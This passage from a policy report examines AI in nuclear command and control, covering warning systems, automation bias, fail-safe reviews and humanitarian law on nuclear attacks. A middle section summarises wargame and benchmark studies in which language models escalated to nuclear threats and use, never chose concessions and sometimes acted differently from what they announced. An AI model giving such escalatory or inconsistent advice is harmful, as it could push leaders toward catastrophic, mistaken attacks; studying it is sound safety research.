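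Relations with Moscow were also calm enough in November 1979 for people to doubt the warning from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been much jumpier during a serious dispute. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubts that a frightened president with five minutes to decide would be much better than a computer.

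The record is too short to prove otherwise. To bring 0.1 false alarms a year down to 0.00025, people would have to reject at least 399 out of every 400. They rejected all eight described here, but even with a 30 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, they would do that about 6 per cent of the time. The record may also be skewed towards successes, because a single failure might have left nobody to study it.

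These are good reasons to distrust people, but weaker reasons to remove them from launch decisions. Someone who can only approve or reject a machine's recommendation to launch cannot make a mistaken launch more likely than if the machine decided alone, unless engineers become careless because they expect that person to catch errors. An impulsive president might start a war without any warning of an attack, but an automatic retaliation system would not prevent that. The drawback of requiring human approval is that it may stop or delay a justified launch.

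The human check also has to add something to the computer's conclusion. Petrov's did, because he knew the computer's faults and thought about what an American attack would look like. An officer who sees only the computer's conclusion and trusts it too much adds very little.

Defensive weapons are a harder comparison, because armed forces have accepted automatic fire from them. Kania explains that they did so because people react too slowly to stop a large number of missiles arriving together. Whether this makes sense depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. If nine alarms in ten are real, as they might be for a ship in battle, firing at once is reasonable unless a mistaken shot would do more than nine times as much harm as failing to fire. If one alarm in a hundred is real, launching at once is reasonable only if waiting during a real attack would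 do at least 99 times as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it is hard to imagine a case in which it would.

Automatic defences have also been subject to some human oversight. In the 1980s, when the United States was developing defences against long-range nuclear missiles, Congress passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for such systems, which would have fired at incoming weapons and not at another country's cities.

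### Which reasons also apply to delivery

Some of these reasons also count against autonomy in delivery. A warhead that flies to the wrong place cannot be taken back, and neither can one launched by mistake. An enemy can mislead a missile's sensors with jamming or decoys, just as it can try to mislead a warning system.

The lack of real cases matters much less for delivering a nuclear weapon than for deciding to launch one, because engineers can test delivery systems. They can repeatedly fly a missile without its warhead and see where it lands. They can also test ship-recognition software on actual ships, although an enemy fleet would behave differently in wartime. No comparable trial exists for the decision to start a nuclear war.

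The risk of an accidental general war comes mainly from launch decisions, because a delivery error happens during an attack that a person has already ordered. People also make the political choice before delivery, as long as the vehicle only navigates. If the weapon selects its own target, part of that choice is left to the machine.

Depp and Scharre would add uncrewed bombers and submarines to the stricter category, because sending one on patrol is not yet a decision to attack. They want people to keep direct physical control of the weapon until someone decides to use it. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. If it had been carrying a nuclear weapon, the army would have lost control of the weapon without anyone having decided to use it.

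## AI that informs the person who decides

A rule that only a person may order a launch does not restrict where that person's information comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives the extreme example of software that processes all the satellite and radar data without anyone checking it, then sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. There is technically a human in the loop because the leader still decides, but he knows nothing about the attack except what the software reports, so he has no basis for disagreeing with it.

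Software could also influence a leader in less obvious ways. It could discard a radar reading as noise, put one war plan at the top of a list, or produce conclusions so quickly that officers feel they have to keep up. Such influence is the main worry in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026). Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks AI that shapes what commanders believe may be more dangerous than AI with direct authority over nuclear weapons.

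### What an error would do in each use

Lin calls it absurd to let AI make the launch decision and uncontroversial to let it complete words in a report. For everything in between, he suggests six signs of lower risk:

- mistakes have small consequences
- companies are already developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear right answer to check it against
- the rest of the system works without the AI
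- an independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails

Lin thinks an application makes more sense the more of these criteria it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

Maintenance meets most of these conditions. Software estimates when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it beforehand. An error wastes a good part or puts a missile out of service for a while, and technicians can check the estimate by inspecting the part. An error affecting a whole class of missiles would be more serious, because a government might doubt its ability to retaliate.

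AI could also strengthen human control. The United States continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debt, drug use or criminal conduct. Lin suggests that software could flag cases for a person to review, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. If the software missed an unreliable officer, the rule that two people must be present would still offer some protection.

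In communications security, software looks for intruders in the network. If it misses one, the intruder may be able to block or forge messages. If it mistakes normal traffic for an attack, it may cut a working link just when a leader needs it. The second error seems most likely after a nuclear strike, when traffic would look nothing like the peacetime data engineers used to train the software. Operators would therefore need a way to bypass it.

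The risk of using AI in planning depends on how much time people have to check its output. Before a conflict, AI could search for the best route for a cruise missile, and planners could spend weeks checking the result. An error they missed might send the missile into air defences. During a crisis, a similar tool might rank the president's options in seconds, and a president with ten minutes to decide might never learn of an option it left out. Lin thinks AI is better suited to finding an optimal route than to recommending a course of action, because there is no clear way to check a recommendation.

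Sensor fusion combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. An error could create a false track or delete a real one. Fusion could also undermine the principle of checking one kind of sensor against another. If a single program merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, one fault can corrupt both. In 1979, direct sensor feeds showed that an attack warning was false, which is a good reason to keep them.

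Attack assessment is the least suitable use of AI by Lin's criteria. It involves interpreting what a detected launch means, and he considers judgements about intent inherently risky for AI. Officers would have minutes to review the AI's assessment, and a mistake could contribute to a nuclear launch.

A prediction that an enemy is about to launch could be even harder to check. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents and contracts that suggest AI is entering American systems for "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and disable the weapons beforehand. Radar can expose a satellite's false report of a missile in flight by finding no missile, but it can't check a prediction about a missile that hasn't been launched. A government that believed a false prediction might strike first.

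Some of the risk comes from AI outside the nuclear system. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack satellites using non-nuclear weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was coming. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon plans to connect NC3, the nuclear command system, to a joint command network in which AI helps interpret incoming data. An AI assessment made for a conventional war could then reach nuclear commanders even if nobody had approved AI for nuclear warning.

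### What is publicly known about adoption

Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Evidence about the United States has since improved a little. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) continued. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that a former head of US Strategic Command had already argued for using AI for this cybersecurity work, with a human in the loop. Agahi writes that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence on possible threats.

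Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, told DefenseScoop in mid-2026 that AI was helping his staff make decisions faster than adversaries do. Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes* carries the interview in Spanish. Its examples mostly concern logistics and routing, and the command also does non-nuclear work, so the interview is weak evidence that AI drafts nuclear war plans.

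In an August speech, Correll said the first nation to fully harness AI responsibly for tasks including command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also warned that adversaries' AI could leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of escalation, Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports. These statements are in tension because faster American decisions would put the same pressure on Russian and Chinese commanders.

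Much less is public about Russia and China, beyond the Chinese investment in AI for early warning that Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019. China's 2024 statement with the United States on human control concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia has also promised human control in some form, but neither commitment reveals what software the country's warning centres run. There is too little evidence to say which of the three countries has gone furthest.

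### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion too much. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses an aircraft identification experiment to compare the two at the United States Military Academy and among the general public.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. Each time, they gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their mind. The recommendation was right or wrong, and came with high or low confidence. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation.

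Recording each participant's first answer lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from ordinary mistakes. A participant who abandons a correct answer after bad advice shows automation bias, while one who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice shows aversion.

Experimental evidence on the strength of automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested such experts.

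That is somewhat reassuring, because officers at a warning centre are trained and have good reason to be careful. However, the survey also notes that difficult predictions can increase the bias, and judging whether a launch is the start of a war is very difficult. Real attacks are also so rare that an officer could work with a system for years without learning how it behaves during one.

Even a moderate bias toward accepting the software's verdict could matter. Suppose that software wrongly labels ten harmless events as attacks, and that an officer who checked each one would catch nine of the errors. If the officer accepted the verdict half the time without checking, about 5.5 errors would go uncaught on average instead of one, even though a human was in the loop in every case.

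Human control therefore depends on whether the person deciding could realistically reach a different conclusion from the software. The person needs some information that has not passed through that software, and time to consider it. It also helps to know how the software fails, as Petrov did in 1983.

Agahi sees a similar danger in conventional war. The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

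### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help write the assessments and options that reach a leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

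In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make the chosen action more severe, and the opponent would not know it was an accident.

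The table shows how often each model reached four levels of the scale. Each percentage is a share of 14 appearances, because a game between a model and its own copy counts as two.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Tactical use or higher (450+) | Strategic threat or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
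| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne uses the figure of 95 per cent for two different results. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21, at least one side reached level 450 or higher. Payne describes the second result as tactical nuclear use, but a game could count towards it without anyone using a nuclear weapon, because level 850 is a threat against cities and level 950 is a final warning.

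Payne mentions three occasions on which a model made a strategic threat before either side had used nuclear weapons. Even if no nuclear weapons were used later in those games, they would still have been used in at least 17 of the 21. The 95 per cent is a share of games, not of decisions, and it includes games that stopped short of all-out nuclear war, which occurred only three times. Gemini chose all-out war once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's choice of a lower nuclear level to it.

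Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to reach level 450, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, in 6.9 per cent of choices.

The rules encouraged some of this behaviour. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The stories also varied with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the rest of the scenario. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 21 games. Newer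 versions have since replaced all three models.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times.

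In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules and deadlines, or from differences between the models, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

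The benchmark's most worrying result for an adviser is inconsistency. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could bring a president opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real strategy.

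The benchmark has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether officials would answer more cautiously or more consistently. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

### What this means for warning systems

These results do not show how accurately AI detects missiles. Software that classifies heat signatures and radar tracks does a different job from a language model that plays a national leader, and engineers can measure its errors by testing it on recordings of launches and harmless objects. How readily a language model threatens nuclear war in a game may also be unrelated to how well it summarises radar data.

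The results matter more for tools that draft assessments of an enemy's intentions or rank possible responses. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that testing such a tool only in calm, open-ended scenarios could make it look more restrained than it is. However, neither study measured whether a person would follow the model's advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But an official could read a confidently worded summary recommending a nuclear threat without knowing that the same model might have recommended talks if asked again.

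### How AI could lower the risk

The case for using AI is strongest where it helps people reject a false alarm. Agahi suggests that, besides matching heat signatures, software could notice unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. This would address a real weakness, because several false alarms began with technical faults. Lin says AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, but warns that in some circumstances it could also produce more false indications of attack.

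Faster analysis could also give people more time to think. If software cut the time it takes to check a warning from four minutes to two, a president with ten minutes would gain two minutes for questions. But commanders might use those two minutes to act sooner, or an enemy might shorten its own procedures in response. The gain is more likely to last if the rules reserve the saved time for human review.

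If officers still saw the raw data, software that could only add reasons to doubt that an attack was under way would be safer still, for the same reason as a machine that can only block a launch.

### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could look for these problems before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

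Isabelle Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews: that a system behaved largely as its designers intended, that reviewers could test it adequately and that human judgement remained central. She also points out that many developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

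A useful review would have to trace the information that reaches a leader back to its sources, including conventional intelligence systems that use AI. Reviewers could then feed false data into a copy of the system and see whether officers noticed and how long they took. They could also check whether officers could still work with the AI switched off. They could repeat these tests after each major software update, since a new version might fail in different ways.

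A government can carry out such a review without waiting for its rivals to agree. But it would probably keep the results secret, so neither its citizens nor its adversaries could tell whether it had fixed the faults the reviewers found.

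## What humanitarian law says about any nuclear attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits what an attack may target and how much harm it may do to civilians. Some nuclear attacks would therefore be unlawful even with accurate intelligence and a perfectly reliable missile. The same limits apply whether or not the weapon steers itself.

A separate body of law, based on the United Nations Charter, governs when a state may use force, chiefly in self-defence. A nuclear attack has to comply with both that law and IHL. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, held in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that even a proportionate act of self-defence must comply with IHL. A country under attack may therefore fight back, but it may not deliberately attack civilians.

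### Civilians, fallout and the environment

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A missile silo or a naval base normally qualifies, but the city around the base does not. A plan to bomb a city in order to kill its inhabitants would break this rule no matter how accurate the missile was.

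IHL also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, defines these as attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

Nuclear weapons have become much more accurate. In *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021), Sagan and Weiner, a political scientist and an international lawyer at Stanford, compare two American weapons. The Polaris A-1 submarine missile of 1960, which they call indiscriminate, carried a 600-kiloton warhead, and half of these missiles would have landed more than 1.8 kilometres from the target. The current B61-12 bomb can reportedly explode with 2 per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and at least half should land within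 about 30 metres of the target.

The lower yield matters at least as much as the accuracy. *The human costs and legal consequences of nuclear weapons* (2016), an article in the Red Cross's law journal, gives the Hiroshima bomb a yield of 16 kilotons and a blast radius of about 1.6 kilometres. The radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. By that rule, the Polaris warhead would have destroyed buildings out to about 5.4 kilometres, and the B61-12 at its lowest setting would destroy them out to about 430 metres.

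These figures leave out radiation. Fallout depends on the yield, the height of the explosion, the wind and the weather, and an attacker controls only the first two. The same article cites research finding that even very small bunker-busting weapons would give tens of thousands of people a fatal dose of radiation if they exploded in or near a populated area. The United States told the court in 1995 that nuclear weapons can be directed at a military objective and so "are not inherently indiscriminate". This is a good response to the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be aimed, but it does not address whether their effects can be contained.

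Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio. At Hiroshima the bomb killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 people in the first phase, about 20,000 of them soldiers. These figures alone do not settle whether the attack was proportionate, because civilian harm must be compared with the military advantage, not with the number of soldiers killed. Several lawyers cited in the article think an attacker must also count foreseeable indirect harm, including long-term harm. For a nuclear weapon, that would presumably include later cancers.

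Britain, France and several other states measure the military advantage of an attack as a whole. On that view, a planner could justify deaths near one silo by the benefit of disarming the enemy's entire force. To be consistent, the planner would also have to count the deaths around all the silos.

The location of the target can therefore decide whether a nuclear attack is lawful. Britain told the court that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause few civilian casualties. Russia also intends to use Poseidon against warships, but even the lowest outside estimate of its yield is about 125 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion that large in a harbour next to a city would be very hard to justify, even if the harbour's naval base were a lawful target.

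Additional Protocol I also prohibits methods of warfare that are meant or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions. A single small explosion high in the air might not meet them, but hundreds of explosions at ground level probably would. The International Court of Justice called these rules powerful constraints on the states that had accepted them. It also held that every state must consider the environment when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

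Fallout can also drift into countries that are not at war. The court found that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons a state uses, but it did not decide whether fallout on neutral territory would break that law. Nauru had argued that the law covers damage from fallout as well as troops crossing a border.

In wars between states, the only ships and aircraft that may attack are warships and military aircraft, according to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, a chapter by the lawyers William Boothby and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg. An uncrewed aircraft can qualify as a military aircraft. Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, but Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think it can if it belongs to the armed forces, carries their markings and is under a commissioned officer's control. They class a nuclear torpedo as a weapon because its owner does not normally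 recover it, so Poseidon would not have to qualify as a warship.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

According to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists ran a "World Court Project" to bring the legality of nuclear weapons before the court. The UN General Assembly then asked the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court's advisory opinion does not bind states, but lawyers on all sides treat it as the main statement of the law.

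The United Nations' case summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, records how the 14 judges voted on each part of the court's answer.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11 to 3 |
| A threat or use that breaks the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous |
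| Any threat or use must comply with IHL and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally break IHL, but the court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote in favour |
| States must negotiate in good faith to achieve nuclear disarmament, and conclude those negotiations | Unanimous |

The majority found no general prohibition because states had banned biological and chemical weapons through specific treaties, but not nuclear ones. Older treaties prohibit poison, but the court noted that states had understood them to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison. Judge Weeramantry disagreed because radiation also poisons people. The court also found no ban in customary law, which develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Too many states still relied on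 nuclear deterrence for such a ban to have developed.

The judges found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules of humanitarian law that protect civilians and combatants, but they did not feel able to conclude that every possible use would break those rules. They were also not persuaded by the argument for small, "clean" weapons, because no state had told them precisely when such a use would be justified or whether it would lead to a larger nuclear war.

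The tied vote overstates the judges' disagreement because it covered two statements at once. Judge Koroma voted against the paragraph but agreed with its first half, except that he wanted to remove the word "generally". Weeramantry also thought every use was illegal. Vice-President Schwebel, an American, thought the first half "not unreasonable" but objected to the second because he believed the law did permit nuclear threats in extraordinary circumstances. His example was a warning that may have deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. At least ten of the 14 judges therefore either accepted that nuclear use would generally be unlawful or found that conclusion reasonable.

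The second half left open whether nuclear use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", meaning one that threatened a state's survival. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for roughly this situation. The court did not say what counts as survival, or whether a state could invoke the survival of an ally.

Judges drew opposite conclusions from the gap. Judge Guillaume, from France, reasoned that states remain free to act where the law gives no guidance, so a state may use nuclear weapons as a last resort to survive. President Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the paragraph, insisted that even a state fighting for survival must obey IHL. His reading fits the rest of the opinion better, because all the judges agreed that any nuclear use must comply with IHL, without an exception for survival. On his view, the only uncertainty is whether any nuclear attack could comply.

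Under the court's opinion, threatening to use a weapon is illegal in any case where using it would be. The court gave the example of threatening force to take another state's territory. By that reasoning, Russia's threat over Estonia in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment would be unlawful whether a person or a computer controlled the launch.

### What the NATO statements exclude

About 174 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which restated some old rules and added new ones. Several NATO members declared when they joined that the protocol did not cover nuclear weapons.

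The states worded their statements differently. *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces the British statement that "the rules introduced by the Protocol" do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. The page *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Canada used almost the same sentence. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also limited their statements to the rules that the Protocol introduced. France went further in 2001 and declared that the Protocol's provisions concern only conventional weapons. Belgium and Spain also referred to the Protocol as a whole.

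The British wording leaves older customary rules in place. The French wording may not achieve much more in practice, because customary law binds France whether or not the Protocol does. The court said in 1996 that all states must obey the rules in the Protocol that merely restated existing custom. Britain told the court it had always accepted that the general principles of IHL apply to nuclear weapons. Ireland, which is outside NATO, made a contrary statement in 1999 that nuclear weapons remain subject to the existing law the court had confirmed, even if the Protocol does not directly govern them.

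The effect of the statements therefore depends on which rules were new in 1977. Few governments now dispute that distinction and proportionality are customary law. The bans on severe environmental damage and on attacking civilians in reprisal are more contested. If the environmental ban was new, Britain could argue that the ban does not restrict its nuclear weapons, but it would still have to weigh environmental damage when judging proportionality.

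Lawyers also disagree about what the negotiators intended. A memorandum from the US military's Strategic Command holds that the negotiators understood from the start that the Protocol's rules would not apply to nuclear weapons. The court said only that the conference had not debated the issue in substance, and it refused to draw any legal conclusion from that. If the negotiators did not share that understanding, the new rules may apply in full to the nuclear weapons of Russia, China and North Korea, which are parties to the Protocol and attached no nuclear statements of their own.

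### The American position

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts that IHL applies to nuclear weapons. *Law of War Considerations In Fielding Nuclear Forces* (Anderson, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's legal manual, under which the law of war governs nuclear weapons "just as it governs the use of conventional weapons". Nuclear guidance from 2013 required all plans to follow the principles of distinction and proportionality, and committed the United States not to target civilians intentionally.

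Ten Strategic Command papers give more detail. The command released them in 2019 after a freedom of information request, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group, published them in February 2026. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises them. Some are partly blacked out. The dated ones run from 1995 to 2018, so the papers are good evidence of how the command's lawyers reasoned over those two decades but weaker evidence of their advice today.

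The lawyers consistently treated nuclear weapons as lawful and subject to the same rules as other weapons. They accepted the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law but maintained that the Protocol as a treaty did not cover nuclear weapons. A memorandum from the late 1990s required legal advisers to review all operational plans and preplanned targets, with "no exceptions for nuclear weapons".

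Economic targets were harder to classify. A 2015 paper described facilities that help the enemy's forces only by paying taxes as normally civilian. It noted that some military handbooks allowed attacks on them, but that American and allied experts disputed this. Before attacking such a facility, planners would need intelligence on who owned it, how it was connected to military operations and what harm an attack would do nearby. An undated briefing distinguished military advantage from "coercive value". By that standard, a power station may be a lawful target if it supplies a missile base, but not if destroying it would only frighten the government.

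According to the papers, a bomber or cruise missile violates a country's sovereignty if it crosses that country without consent on its way to the target. A ballistic missile needs no permission from the countries below because it passes through space. The rule for cruise missiles would also apply to Russia's Burevestnik.

A 2018 briefing described the proportionality judgement as "highly open-ended". Subordinates must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they do not ordinarily have to second-guess a superior's view of proportionality. Most of the legal checking therefore happens at the planning stage. Anderson also wants leaders to study the effects of each weapon in peacetime, because they would have little time or attention for indirect effects during a nuclear crisis. But a target that was lawful when planners reviewed it may be unlawful on the day of an attack if, for example, refugees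 have gathered nearby.

Sagan and Weiner agree with the US government that the law permits some nuclear attacks. They think an attack on enemy missiles could be proportionate if it prevented or greatly reduced the expected harm to American and allied populations and did proportionately less harm abroad. But they think American doctrine does not fully follow the law it accepts. They consider it illegal to aim a small arsenal at cities, as some strategists recommend. They also consider it illegal to attack an enemy's whole political leadership, since only leaders who are in the military chain of command or directly taking part in the fighting are lawful targets. And they reject the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's apparent suggestion that the United States could target civilians in reprisal.

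Sagan and Weiner's most difficult criticism for nuclear planners concerns deterrence. They argue that if a state aims only at military bases but counts on the civilian deaths nearby to frighten its enemy, those deaths are no longer incidental and the plan is unlawful. Strategic Command's own distinction between military advantage and coercive value supports their argument. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because the same list of targets could be lawful or unlawful depending on why the state chose it.

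Their test for attacks on missiles also depends heavily on what the leader believes. Destroying missiles that the enemy is about to launch could save millions of people, which might outweigh very high civilian losses, but the attack saves nobody if the warning of a launch is false. Britain, Germany and other states judge commanders on the information available to them at the time, so a leader who reasonably relied on a false warning might not have broken the proportionality rule. Software that produced a convincing false warning could therefore lead to an attack that was lawful on the information available but killed huge numbers of people without saving anyone.

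It is hard to tell how much the law would restrain a president. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that an officer who carried out an unlawful order, including a nuclear one, could go to jail for life. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2025), in *Where Would We Be with Nuclear Weapons Without International Law?*, argue that legal rules influence leaders more than people imagine. Their example is Tony Blair, who wanted supportive legal advice before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Blair got that advice and joined the invasion, so the example is better evidence that leaders want legal cover than that the law restrains them. Fear of nuclear retaliation could also explain why no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

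### The Red Cross and the prohibition treaty

The Red Cross is much more doubtful that a nuclear attack could be lawful. In 2011 the international Red Cross and Red Crescent movement said it found it difficult to envisage how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with IHL. *The human costs and legal consequences of nuclear weapons*, which is not an official statement, concludes that a nuclear attack in or near a populated area would be indiscriminate, and that lawyers should presume an attack anywhere else to be illegal as well. A state could still argue that a particular attack, such as one on warships far out at sea, would be an exception to that presumption.

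The United States and the Red Cross largely agree on the basic rules but disagree about the facts. The American position is strongest if a government can keep an attack small, predict the fallout and prevent the war from escalating. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that it had too little information on those points. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg wrote their legal guides for people involved in nuclear operations, but they concede that the states opposed to all nuclear use "argue persuasively".

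Any nuclear attack is illegal for states that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, make, possess, station, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so. The treaty makes no exception for self-defence, small weapons or remote targets, and it applies whether a person or a machine controls the launch.

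The treaty binds only the states that join it. More than 70 have done so, including Ireland, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO. Its ban could affect other states if it became customary law, but the reliance on deterrence that prevented this in 1996 continues. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2017 that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law.

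Older regional treaties do restrict nuclear-armed states. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have ratified a protocol to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco that prohibits them from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's Latin American and Caribbean parties. Strategic Command's lawyers treated this prohibition as legally binding. However, Britain and the United States reserved the right to reconsider if one of those parties committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-armed state.

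## Applying IHL to a weapon that cannot be recalled

IHL also requires attackers to take "precautions in attack" when they prepare and carry out an attack. They must check the target, look for a less harmful way to get the same result, and stop if the facts change. A bomber crew with a radio can do this almost until it drops the bomb, but a torpedo may be out of contact for days after its release.

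Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's first book on the subject applies these duties to nuclear weapons in numbered rules, each with a commentary. The rules are the two lawyers' reading of existing law and are not binding in themselves. In 2025 they edited a successor volume, *The Law on Nuclear Weapons*. Its panel included experts from nuclear-armed states, states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and states that consider the weapons unlawful, according to the Lieber Institute's *Is Nuclear Weapons Law Stopping the Nukes?* (2025). The rules discussed below come from the earlier book.

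### Precautions before release

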